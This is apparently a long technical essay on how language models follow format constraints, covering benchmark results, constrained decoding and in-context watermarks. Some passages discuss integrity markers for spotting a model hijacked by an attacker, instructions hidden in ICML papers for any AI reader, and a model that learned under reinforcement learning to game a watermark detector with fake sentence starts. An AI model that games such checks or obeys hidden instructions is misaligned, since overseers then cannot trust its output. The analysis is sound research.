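If hidden letters were the main cause of misses, the first row should have the highest miss rate. The published results don't allow a clean comparison because they use the benchmark's own categories, and its "words" category mixes the first three rows. Splitting the results by constraint would not help much, because IFBench's 300 prompts include only about five per constraint, and a model that fails all five could still have a true pass rate of up to 43 percent.

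The categories are still informative. The table below gives pass rates for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before and after extra training in following constraints. It also gives the average pass rate over the 14 models in ComplexIF.

| IFBench category | Tülu 3 before | Tülu 3 after | ComplexIF average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% | 33.4% |
| Sentence | 13.3% | 36.7% | 19.7% |
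| Count | 45.3% | 53.1% | 41.4% |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% | 53.1% |

Layout rules, which make up the "format" category, have the highest pass rates in two of the three columns, as the sorting procedure would suggest. The "sentence" results are harder to explain by spelling. That category has only three rules, one requiring each sentence to be longer than the last by a set number of words, another requiring a keyword in a particular sentence, and the third requiring more and more alliteration. None requires knowing more than the first letter of a word, yet in ComplexIF this category had a lower pass rate than "words", which holds most of the letter rules. Counting words and planning sentences seem to cause at least as many misses as letters do.

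Copying rules, an even clearer case, ask a model to repeat a given text and do nothing else, which it can do by reproducing tokens it has already received. The ComplexIF models followed these rules only 23.6 percent of the time, probably because the instructions conflict. The rule forbids answering a request that is repeated throughout the rest of the conversation.

Training explains another large share of the misses. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with reinforcement learning, using the checker's result as the reward. Its pass rate on "words" rose from 7.0 to 48.1 percent with the same tokenizer, so many of the original misses cannot have been unavoidable effects of tokenization. The improvement may partly reflect practice on similar rules. The training constraints were supposed to differ from the test constraints, but both sets include a rule that a keyword must appear at a given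 position in a given sentence. A trained model can also follow the rules without giving a useful reply. When asked to solve a problem about flower prices using certain keywords, one model printed the keywords over and over in bold and gave no solution.

The hardest constraint in ComplexIF, and the closest to an acrostic, requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models failed in all 369 of their combined attempts, about 31 each. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 of 31, so the task is possible. Because the samples are small, the Wilson intervals for the success rates are wide. The interval runs from 5 to 29 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and reaches up to 11 percent for each of the twelve models that never succeeded.

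A model that usually starts a sentence with the right letter can still score this low, because it has to do so 26 times in a row. If it got each sentence right 92.5 percent of the time, independently, it would complete the alphabet in about 13 percent of attempts, which is Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate. At 80 percent per sentence, it would succeed about three times in a thousand. The story must also have exactly 26 sentences and still follow the rule after the user asks for changes in later turns. An acrostic watermark whose detector tolerates a few wrong initials would be much easier to satisfy.

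### The Spelling Bee study

Some tasks do depend on nearly every letter. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) used 58 daily puzzles from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee. Each puzzle gives seven letters and asks for words of at least four letters that use only those seven and include a specified one. If the letters are A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W is required, "wagon" is valid but "along" is not. The average puzzle has 47 solutions. They tested seven models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and five sizes of Qwen3) with various amounts of reasoning, for a total of 28 configurations.

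They scored each list of words on precision (the share of words the model offered that were solutions) and recall (the share of solutions that the model found). The F1 score combines the two.

| Model, best setting | Precision | Recall | F1 | Words offered per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.8% | 68.0% | 0.761 | 34.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.1% | 57.4% | 0.680 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.7% | 23.3% | 0.343 | 12.7 |

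GPT-5-mini's F1 score is more than double that of Qwen3 32B, but most of the gap is in recall. Qwen3 32B produced far fewer words, and four in five of them were right. For a format constraint, precision is more relevant because it comes closer to measuring how often the model breaks the rules in what it writes. The two models' precision differs by only nine points. Precision somewhat understates compliance, since it counts a word as wrong if it obeys the letter rules but the newspaper's editors left it out.

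The experiment does not show that tokenization caused the gap. The three families have different tokenizers, but they also differ in training data, training methods and probably size, and the experiment did not vary the tokenizer while holding the rest fixed. Tuck and Verma say they cannot separate the possible causes. Results differed widely even within the Qwen3 family, whose members share a tokenizer. F1 rose by 83 percent from the smallest model to the largest, and turning reasoning on added 0.197 for the largest. But the 14-billion-parameter model got worse as its reasoning budget grew.

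In the study, models also often missed common words that most people found. About 93 percent of human players found "data", but 89 percent of the models' attempts missed it. "Poop" and "loll" gave similar results. Tuck and Verma suggest that models avoid words with unusual letter patterns even when they know them. Part of the effect comes from the choice of models, since 20 of the 28 configurations are Qwen3 models that missed most words of every kind. A tokenizer that stores "data" as a single token might also contribute by hiding its letters, but nobody compared words that are split into tokens in different ways.

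### Misses that the tokenizer cannot explain

If a model follows a rule in one situation and breaks it in another while using the same tokenizer, the cause must be something that changed between the two situations. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) varied which part of the output the rule applied to. The study gave six open models 300 questions, each with one of six rules: write in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, write in capitals, or use no commas. In one condition the rule applied to the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps before the answer. In the other it applied to reasoning that the model had to write out in its main response.

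On average, models followed the rule in 57.3 percent of main responses and 15.6 percent of traces. In traces, the rates for capitals and JSON were zero for every model, although GPT-OSS 120B was able to write JSON in 75 percent of main responses. The 15.6 percent average overstates how well models can follow the rule in traces, because the researchers set the word limit at a length that about a fifth of unconstrained traces would meet by chance.

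The disclaimer rule is a closing marker, which the sorting procedure places among the easiest constraints, but GPT-OSS 20B never followed it in its traces. Kwon and colleagues then trained this model on 238 examples of traces that obeyed such rules. Compliance rose from zero to 14 percent for the disclaimer rule, from zero to 35 percent for capitals, and from 11 to 27 percent overall. They suspect that developers reward models for correct final answers and pay little attention to the form of the trace. An owner should expect a far higher baseline miss rate for a marker in the reasoning trace than for the same marker at the end of the reply.

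Models also tended to follow the rules less often in their traces on harder question sets, meaning those where they scored lower. The evidence is thin, with only five question sets per model, and for DeepSeek-R1 the relation nearly vanished once Kwon and colleagues controlled for trace length. Even so, a baseline measured on easy questions could underestimate how often a model breaks the rule on hard ones.

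The wording of a request can also cause a model to break the rule. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* introduces WISE, a test suite that asks for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words on 100 short tasks. The figures below are averages over 11 models, with three answers for each combination of model, task and wording. The last row comes from a second run, in which the plain wording scored 49.2 percent.

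| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

Every row requires the same output, so the output's tokenization can't be the cause. Negative phrasing is only part of the explanation. In a separate comparison of nine models, a positive instruction with the number at the end of the sentence scored 36.7 percent, much closer to the "avoid" version (33.8 percent) than to the plain version (54.9 percent). Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain everything either. All five human annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, but the models still did 12 points worse with it.

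The effect of wording varied widely between models. When the rule was to use a keyword exactly once, the "avoid" wording cut GPT-4o mini's pass rate from 70.3 to 9.3 percent but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 88.0 to 91.0 percent. For a JSON rule, "avoid" was the best wording on average. No phrase is reliable for every model and rule, and a baseline measured with one phrase does not carry over to another.

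The width of an interval also depends on which models it is meant to cover, as the WISE results show. The average loss from the "avoid" wording was 20.5 points. For these 11 models alone, the interval for that loss is 17.8 to 23.1 points. For models and providers in general, it is three times as wide, from 12.9 to 29.0 points. An owner with a single system needs the loss measured on that system rather than an average across models.

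In *IFHierBench* (2026), the hardest type of constraint was an exact length in characters. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash met it 68 to 90 percent of the time, and the other four models only 24 to 32 percent. Two explanations fit these results. The first is that tokens vary in length, which makes characters hard to count. *IFHierBench* suggests a second, that models trained on IFEval-style rules get little practice with character counts because IFEval has a checker for word counts but none for character counts.

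### A test that isolates the tokenizer

The ideal experiment would change only the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025) comes close, with 14 models that have the same architecture, training data and starting values but different tokenizers. If errors on a word vary across these models according to whether the tokenizer splits it, the tokenizer is the cause. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for damaged input. Replacing one character changed the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as dropping a word. Models with the same tokenizer reacted similarly to the replaced character, while models with different tokenizers diverged.

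An owner usually cannot swap a finished model's tokenizer, but can choose test words that the tokenizer splits differently. Comparing short tokens with long ones would mix the effect of token length with that of word frequency, because BPE gives frequent words their own tokens and models know frequent words better. A fairer test needs to control for word frequency.

1. Choose a rule that depends on letters, such as "End your answer with the word ___ spelled backwards". The checker only has to compare two strings.
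2. Collect words of one length, say eight letters, and look up how the tokenizer cuts each of them when it follows a space.
3. Pair each word that stays whole with one that the tokenizer splits, matching the two for frequency in a large body of text and for the number of repeated letters.
4. Run all the words with the same tasks, wording and settings, and compare the miss rates of the two groups.
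5. Repeat the run with a rule that needs no spelling, such as ending the answer with the word as it stands.

If the split words do worse only under the spelling rule, the tokenizer is the likely cause. If they do worse under both rules, something else about them is causing trouble, perhaps that they are less familiar despite the matching. If both groups miss equally often, the owner should look at planning, wording or training first. The test needs about 200 words in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10 and 20 percent. Close matches may be scarce because the tokenizer splits few common words and keeps few rare ones whole.

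When no matched words are left, the owner can compare a word with itself. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" only when no space precedes it, for instance directly after an opening quotation mark. The owner can put the word in the prompt both with and without quotation marks, which changes how it is split but keeps its frequency, length and meaning the same. The quotation marks themselves might affect how often the model breaks the rule, so the owner should also test words that the tokenizer splits the same way in both positions, and subtract any difference found for those words.

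Typing spaces or hyphens between the letters of a word forces the tokenizer to split it. Uzan and Pinter object that this also adds noise, lengthens the input and makes it less like the text the model was trained on. Any of these effects, rather than the visible letters, could then explain a change in the miss rate.

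## Forcing the format during generation

Constrained decoding forces a format by blocking, at each step, the tokens that would break it. Anyone who controls the software that picks each token can use it instead of relying on the model to follow a rule. OpenAI's API offers it as "structured outputs", and open-source libraries such as Outlines and Guidance provide it for models that people run themselves.

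### Blocking tokens one step at a time

The recipe in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) works with any language model:

1. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability.
2. The software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the rule, and sets the probability of all others to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
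4. It picks a token, adds it to the text, updates its record of how far the format has got, and starts again.

Suppose the output must be a JSON object, which begins with an opening brace. The model gives `The` a probability of 0.60, `Ok` 0.30, `{` 0.08 and `{"` 0.02. Only the last two are allowed. Their probabilities sum to 0.10, and dividing by that sum raises `{` to 0.8 and `{"` to 0.2. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this sum the feasible mass, α. An allowed token with probability p therefore gets a new probability of p/α. A small α means the model would probably have written something else.

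The finished text always has the right format, unless the output reaches its length limit first and stops before the closing brace.

### Banning a letter, then a word

A text without the letter "e" (a lipogram) is easy to force, because a text contains no "e" exactly when none of its tokens does. The owner searches the vocabulary once and blocks every token that contains "e" or "E". In the toy vocabulary, this removes six of the ten merged tokens and leaves `lo`, `low`, `low_` and `wi`. The model doesn't need to know how any token is spelled, because the software gets the letters from the vocabulary.

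*Gatsby without the 'E'* (Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to rewrite *The Great Gatsby*. The versions written by three language models had no words containing an "e", compared with 37.5 percent of the words in the original.

The four example constraints can be forced in much the same way:

| Constraint | What the software tracks | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
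| End with a set marker | Whether the text so far ends with the marker | The end of the text, until it does |
| Write in capitals | Nothing | Every token with a lower-case letter |
| Use the letter "e" exactly ten times | The number of "e"s so far | Tokens that would take the total past ten, and the end of the text before it reaches ten |
| Begin successive sentences with given letters | Sentence ends and the next letter due | At the start of a sentence, tokens that begin with any other letter |

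The letter count was the hardest of the four for a model to meet unaided, but a program can count letters without error. The model still has to write sensible text within the limit. If it uses its tenth "e" mid-sentence, it must finish the text without another.

Banning a word is harder than banning a letter. GPT-2 has a token for "the", but blocking it doesn't keep the word out of the text. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that the model can also write `t` and then `he`, or `th` and then `e`. Blocking all these pieces would exclude too much, since `he` is also a word and `t` is needed in many other words. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023) presents a writing tool that filters the vocabulary, and acknowledges that the tool has the same weakness. Its filters assume that a model writes each word in one step, and most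 models don't indicate whether a token is a whole word or part of one.

The software therefore has to compare the banned word with the text generated so far, however the model divides that text into tokens. Even then, it cannot block the "e" after "th", because the word might turn out to be "then" or "these". It has to wait until the text reads "the" and then block spaces and punctuation. The model must then extend the word into a longer one, whether or not that word fits the sentence. Going back and rewriting the word would avoid this, but blocking alone cannot remove tokens already generated.

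### Where tokens and characters don't line up

Format rules are usually written in terms of characters, and the symbols they mention often end in the middle of a token. For example, some tokenizers treat the `():` in the Python line `def main():` as a single token, although it contains three separate symbols in Python. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined code in six programming languages with seven tokenizers. For every tokenizer except Gemma's, more than half of the punctuation marks ended inside a longer token.

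Software that allows only tokens matching a single symbol would make the model write the three characters separately, which it has rarely seen in training. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* warns that this can harm quality. The better method is to check each candidate token's characters in order and allow the token if the rule accepts the whole sequence. This is easy to get wrong, and *Pitfalls, Subtleties, and Techniques in Automata-Based Subword-Level Constrained Generation* reports subtle faults, some in existing libraries, that can make a model perform worse.

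A second mismatch arises when a prompt ends in the middle of a token. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the prompt "Hello wor" to OLMo2-1B, a small open model. The model gives the obvious continuation, "ld", a probability of only 0.0005. Given just "Hello", it gives the token ` world` a probability of 0.03, which is 60 times as high. The tokenizer always encodes " world" as one token, so the model never saw ` wor` followed by `ld` in training, and it predicts that a word beginning with the token ` wor` is something other than "world".

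Forcing a format can create the same problem. When software inserts fixed text, such as a field name and an opening quotation mark, and then lets the model continue, it forces a token boundary where the insertion ends. Ending the insertion on a whole word does not always prevent this problem. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence in Chinese or German, or a piece of code, and supplied the first part of the repetition. When that part ended at a natural boundary that fell inside a token, accuracy was 60 to 95 points lower than when it ended between tokens, and larger models did no better.

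One remedy, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate only text that begins with the removed characters. ByteSampler, a method by Hayase and colleagues, is more thorough. It collects every canonical token sequence that covers the prompt, including those whose last token runs past the end of the prompt. For "Hello wor" these include `Hello| wor` and `Hello| world`. It then groups the sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group, which turns the subword model into one that predicts bytes.

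They tested ByteSampler on 100,000 English documents, each cut off at a random character, and measured the error in bits per character. OLMo2-1B scored 6.94 bits with plain tokenization of the prompt and 0.87 with ByteSampler, almost the same as the 0.85 it achieves when it predicts whole tokens from a proper token boundary. These scores are equivalent to giving the right character a probability of 0.8 percent with plain tokenization and 55 percent with ByteSampler. The most probable next character was right 29.5 percent of the time with plain tokenization, 71.6 percent with token healing and 81.6 percent with ByteSampler.

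Random cuts usually fall inside a word, so the difference would be much smaller for English prompts that end with whole words. Ending on a whole word would help less in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. On Chinese text, also cut at random, ByteSampler reduced the error of a small Qwen3 model from 5.47 to 3.43 bits. The correction adds less than one token of computation per prompt if the model goes back to whole tokens after the first one.

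Blocking can also push a model into non-canonical token sequences. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) describes a rule that forces the word "racecar", whose canonical tokens are `race` and `car`. A rule that checks only characters also allows `r` as the first token, and the model may assign `r` a higher probability. The model must then continue from a sequence it never saw in training. Banning the token for "the" has a similar effect, because it removes the canonical way to write the word and leaves the others. Banning the letter "e" doesn't cause this problem, because the canonical tokenization of a text without "e" contains only tokens without "e".

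Software can also block non-canonical sequences. For a pure BPE tokenizer, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so the software only has to compare each candidate token with the one before it. In the toy vocabulary, this check would block `est_` after `new`, because the tokenizer would have merged them. The benefit is small when no other rule is in force. Vieira and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed 161.5 bits to encode a passage of newspaper text, and 160.1 bits when non-canonical sequences were excluded.

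Finally, some tokens are not valid characters on their own. The mathematical symbol "∀" takes three bytes in UTF-8, and a tokenizer may put the first two in one token and the third in another. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) prove in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that a model with such incomplete tokens in its vocabulary can produce invalid UTF-8, because it can write one of them and stop. This affects all the model families they list, including those of OpenAI, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral.

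Constrained decoding that checks characters fails when a character is split across tokens, because there is no complete character to check after the first token. SynCode, a constrained decoding tool, crashed on all 100 tests that asked for a single emoji. After its developers rewrote the rules to work on bytes, it crashed on none of them, and the model chose the right emoji 62 percent of the time.

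### Why blocking changes the odds

Even when the software handles every token correctly, blocking rule-breaking tokens one step at a time gives different results from letting the model answer freely and keeping only the answers that obey the rule. Suppose a model names a colour in two words, and the rule forbids the letter "e". The first word is "dark" with probability 0.8 or "soft" with probability 0.2. After "dark", the model writes "blue" with probability 0.95 and "pink" with 0.05. After "soft", it writes "blue" with probability 0.10 and "pink" with 0.90.

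| Answer without "e" | Model's own probability | Share of all answers without "e" | Probability with step-by-step blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark pink | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 18% | 80% |
| soft pink | 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 | 82% | 20% |

Neither first word contains an "e", so the software blocks nothing at the first step, and "dark" keeps its 80 percent. After "dark", the software blocks "blue", which leaves only "pink". The model therefore answers "dark pink", which it would rarely have done without blocking, because the first step doesn't account for "dark" almost always leading to a forbidden word. Step-by-step blocking divides an answer's original probability by the total probability of the words allowed at each step. For "dark pink" that is 0.04 / (1 × 0.05) = 0.8, and for "soft pink" it is 0.18 / (1 × 0.90) = 0.2.

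Generating complete answers and discarding those with an "e" would give the right shares but take four or five attempts per answer. This is infeasible for longer texts. If 37.5 percent of words contain an "e", as in *Gatsby*, and words are independent, a 100-word passage would avoid the letter less than once in 10²⁰ attempts.

Vieira and colleagues describe a compromise in which the software generates a batch of answers with step-by-step blocking, weights each by the product of its feasible masses, and chooses among them according to those weights. This correction matters most when the software blocks tokens to which the model assigned high probability. When Vieira and colleagues blocked non-canonical sequences, the blocked tokens had so little probability that the uncorrected method worked about as well.

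### What forcing costs in meaning and accuracy

Balasubramanian and colleagues scored each paragraph of their lipograms for similarity to the original *Gatsby*, where 1 means the same. The best model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, scored 0.71, which is hard to interpret because deleting every "e" scored 0.61. Llama's version had no more grammar mistakes than the original, but it changed the meaning. On the first page, where the narrator recalls his father's advice, "he told me" became "I told him". A checker for the letter "e" would accept this text, and so might a reader who did not know the book.

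Stricter rules caused greater losses. Forbidding any one of the 16 rarest letters made little difference, but forbidding all five vowels produced rows of brackets. Part of this loss comes from the rule itself rather than the blocking, since a human writer who avoids "e" also has to rephrase. The figures may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had trained the model on paraphrasing and kept the best of ten versions of each paragraph. Without that training, similarity on the first 200 paragraphs fell from 0.69 to 0.30.

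JSON is a cleaner test because it restricts how a model presents an answer but not the answer itself. Recent studies disagree about how much it reduces accuracy. Reddy and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model solved 76.0 percent of the problems with an ordinary prompt, 70.8 percent when the prompt asked for JSON, and 47.6 percent when software also forced the model to produce it. Across the six models, forcing JSON lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 percentage points compared with only asking for it.

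In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found nearly the opposite. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and forcing it lowered them by 1.6. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that forcing the format helped when they kept the prompt and the expected format the same. One of their tasks was to join the last letters of four names. When the software allowed only four-letter answers, a small Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 60.7 to 66.1 percent.

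Nguyen and colleagues also prove that forcing cannot reduce the probability of the right answer, provided that the format allows that answer and the model has already finished reasoning. The colour example is consistent with this, since both permitted answers became more probable, though by very different amounts. Whether the model has finished reasoning probably explains much of the disagreement. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a format that has room only for the answer. It gives 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, but when it first wrote a free draft, it gave the correct answer, 14. The forced format seems to have left it no space to reason, whereas Lee and colleagues' models could reason inside the structured output.

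Drafting first is therefore the usual remedy, but it doesn't always recover the whole loss. It raised the score of Reddy and colleagues' largest model from 47.6 to 58.6 percent, still well below the model's 76.0 percent with no format. The remedy may be unnecessary for newer commercial models. Lee and colleagues found no loss from forced JSON in Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.4 nano also handled forced JSON well, but it lost 59 points on mathematics when the software forced XML, another notation for structured data.

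Forcing the format is riskier for small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that the format can take up a material part of the capacity of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which may then give a wrong answer in a valid format. Forcing can also slow models down. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long to answer school mathematics problems with forcing as without it.

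### Forced formats and monitoring

A forced format is no evidence that the model is still following its owner's instructions. Suppose an owner uses a closing marker as an integrity check. If the software prevents the reply from ending without the marker, a model that has switched to an attacker's instructions will produce it just as reliably as an uncompromised one. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the marker if the model is compromised divided by the probability if it is not, is then 1, so seeing the marker should not change the owner's opinion. The same would be true of DataSentinel's secret key if the software forced the model to repeat it.

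If a forced marker is missing, the likely causes are a length limit, a software fault, or someone turning the constraint off. The last would be a serious finding about the software around the model, but not about whether the model follows instructions.

Some evidence remains in the probabilities before blocking. If a model normally gives the marker a probability near 1 at the end of a reply but then gives it 0.001, the software will still write the marker, but the feasible mass will have dropped sharply. An owner who can record the feasible mass could treat such a drop as a warning. None of these studies tested this, and it would need its own baseline, because Reddy and colleagues found feasible masses near zero at the start of forced JSON in models that nobody had attacked.

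A simpler arrangement is to force only the parts that other programs depend on. The software can guarantee the braces and field names, while the marker goes inside a free-text field where the model can leave it out.

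## Using a format as a watermark

A forced marker can still show that a model wrote a text, which is the purpose of a watermark, even though it is useless as an integrity check. People who can only write prompts have to ask the model for the mark and hope that it complies, but whoever runs the model can build the mark into the choice of tokens. To detect that kind of mark, a detector has to turn the finished text back into tokens, which may differ from the ones the model generated.

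### Three marks that a prompt can ask for

*In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed in-context watermarks. ICWBench, a 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests three kinds of them. Each has a secret key. The model's prompt includes this key, and the detector uses it later.

| Family | Secret key | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Token set | A random fifth of the English tokens in the vocabulary | Use as many of these tokens as possible |
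| First letters | 13 random letters | Favour words that begin with these letters |
| Sentence acrostic | A random string of 18 letters | Begin successive sentences with these letters, in order |

For the first two families, the detector counts matches and measures how far the count lies above chance:

z = (X − np₀) / √(np₀(1 − p₀))

Here n is the number of different tokens that the detector scores, X is how many of them match the key, and p₀ is the share that would match by chance. If an answer has 200 different tokens and the key covers a fifth of the vocabulary, an average of 40 tokens would match by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 5.66. If 54 match, z = 14 / 5.66 = 2.47. In a normal distribution, only 1 percent of unmarked answers would score above 2.33, so 14 extra matches would be enough for detection.

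Liu and colleagues set the threshold from measured scores instead of relying on that assumption. Each model answered the same 500 questions with and without the instruction, and its threshold was the score that 1 percent of its unmarked answers exceeded. This was sensible, because ordinary text doesn't always fit the assumption. In the unmarked texts they prepared for training, the average z for first letters was −2.06 instead of 0. Each threshold depends on only about five high-scoring unmarked answers, though, so small differences between detection rates mean little.

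The acrostic needs a different count because the order of the letters matters. The detector collects the first letter of each sentence and finds the largest number of secret letters that appear in the right order, with gaps allowed. If the secret is WATER and the sentences begin with W, A, S, T and R, four secret letters appear in order. The detector then shuffles the initials many times to estimate how many would match by chance. Over all possible orders of these five letters, the average is 2.42 and the standard deviation is 0.64, so z = (4 − 2.42) / 0.64 = 2.47. One in 24 orders matches four letters by chance, so a real watermark needs a longer string.

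An all-or-nothing checker would reject the same text because of the missing "E". The two kinds of scoring diverge more as the string gets longer. A model that gets each initial right 90 percent of the time, independently, would complete an 18-letter acrostic in 15 percent of attempts. It would place about 16 letters correctly on average, whereas shuffled initials would usually match six or seven. Graded scoring probably explains much of the difference between two Gemini results. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed only 4 of 31 stories with sentences from A to Z, while ICWBench's detector recognised the acrostics of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, every time.

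### Detection rates for 14 models

The table gives the share of marked answers that the detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A detector that flagged answers at random would score 0.010.

| Model | Token set | First letters | Acrostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.030 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.040 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.022 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
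| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.011 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.098 | 0.642 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.020 | 0.549 | 0.983 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.020 | 0.059 | 0.551 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.824 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.992 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0.030 | 0.277 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.020 | 0.252 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.245 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.020 | 0.166 | 0.908 |
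| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.985 |

No model scored above 0.12 on token sets, and most did little better than chance. The first-letter results range from 0.004 for GPT-5.4 nano to 1.000 for Gemini 3 Pro. Acrostics worked with nearly every model, although Qwen3-14B scored only 0.245.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote badly to get its perfect first-letter score. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that another model would have to choose between at each step. Gemini's first-letter answers had a perplexity of 67.6, against 3.5 to 13.6 for the other models. GPT-4o mini, which graded the answers, gave them 3.94 out of 5, the lowest grade in the study. The watermark doesn't require bad writing, since Claude Opus 4.5 reached a detection rate of 0.983 with a perplexity of 7.0 and a grade of 4.92.

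### Why the acrostic is the easiest

The token set was the hardest of the three marks for almost every model, even though a model can use a token without knowing its letters. This suggests that spelling was not the main difficulty. The acrostic and first-letter marks both require knowing first letters, so that knowledge can't explain the acrostic's success. The detector caught 98.5 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's acrostics but only 1.5 percent of its first-letter answers, although the model used the same tokenizer for both.

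The families differ in several other ways that could matter more. With Qwen3's tokenizer, the prompt lists a fifth of the English tokens, about 17,700, and the model has to take that list into account for every word it chooses. The acrostic's key has 18 letters and affects only the first word of each sentence, so the rest of the sentence can read normally.

The acrostic instructions are also more helpful than the token-set instructions. They describe a procedure in which the model keeps track of the next letter, tries to begin a sentence with it, and drops it after three misses in a row. The token-set prompt contains only an instruction to use as many of the tokens as possible without harming quality.

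The acrostic probably also benefits from how it is scored. A first-letter key that contains common initials such as "s" and "t" can raise the score of an unmarked answer, which raises the threshold for all answers. The acrostic's detector compares each text with shuffled versions of its own initials, so common letters give no advantage.

Tokenization may make token sets harder to use. Many tokens are word fragments, and a writer can't easily use a fragment on purpose, because the tokenizer merges it into a longer token in most words that contain it. But ICWBench did not vary the tokenizer, the key length or the instruction style separately, so its results don't show how much each contributes. Acrostic results also differ widely between Qwen3 models that share a tokenizer, with Qwen3-235B reaching 0.937 and Qwen3-14B 0.245.

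### Training removes most of the failures

Liu and colleagues then trained two of the models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, in two stages. In the first, one copy of the model answered questions without the instruction in its prompt, while software raised the odds of tokens that carry the mark, about twentyfold for token sets and first letters. They trained a second copy, with the instruction but without the software, to match the first copy's probabilities. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded answers with a high z-score.

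Qwen3-14B's average detection rate across the three families rose from 0.100 to 0.974, and GPT-OSS-20B's rose from 0.337 to 0.968. On token sets alone, Qwen3-14B's rate rose from 0.020 to 0.941. The tokenizer stayed the same, so the earlier failures were not a fixed limit of subword models. The gains also held for keys not seen in training, a reworded instruction, and questions about medicine and finance. Qwen3-14B's token-set answers became less predictable, with perplexity rising from 3.0 to 5.7, but their grades hardly changed.

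Reinforcement learning without the first stage taught Qwen3-14B to exploit the detector's definition of a sentence start. The model scored 0.994 on acrostics by splitting words and adding odd formatting, which put the right letters where the detector's rules marked the start of a sentence, even when no real sentence began there.

Editing can remove the watermark even from a well-trained model's text. After another language model paraphrased the trained Qwen3-14B's answers once, 39 percent of the acrostics, 37 percent of the first-letter answers and 55 percent of the token-set answers fell below the detection threshold. Summarising an answer and expanding it again harmed acrostics most, because it replaces the sentences that carry the letters. The detector then separated marked from unmarked answers only slightly better than chance.

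### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The mark ICML hid in its papers was simpler than ICWBench's three. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the PDF for any language model reading it to include both phrases in the review. Following this instruction is easier than following the sorting procedure, because the model only has to copy tokens from its prompt.

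Some reviewers worked under a policy that banned language models, and others under one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. The organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed to the ban. They identified 795 reviews by 506 people, and a person inspected every flagged review to rule out cases where the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden instruction. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

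Such penalties are defensible only if false alarms are extremely rare. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the method and show in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* that choosing the phrases at random provides this protection. A human reviewer doesn't know which phrases the organisers drew, so the reviewer's style can't favour them. If a human review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary, the chance that they include both phrases drawn for the paper under review is about 3 in a billion.

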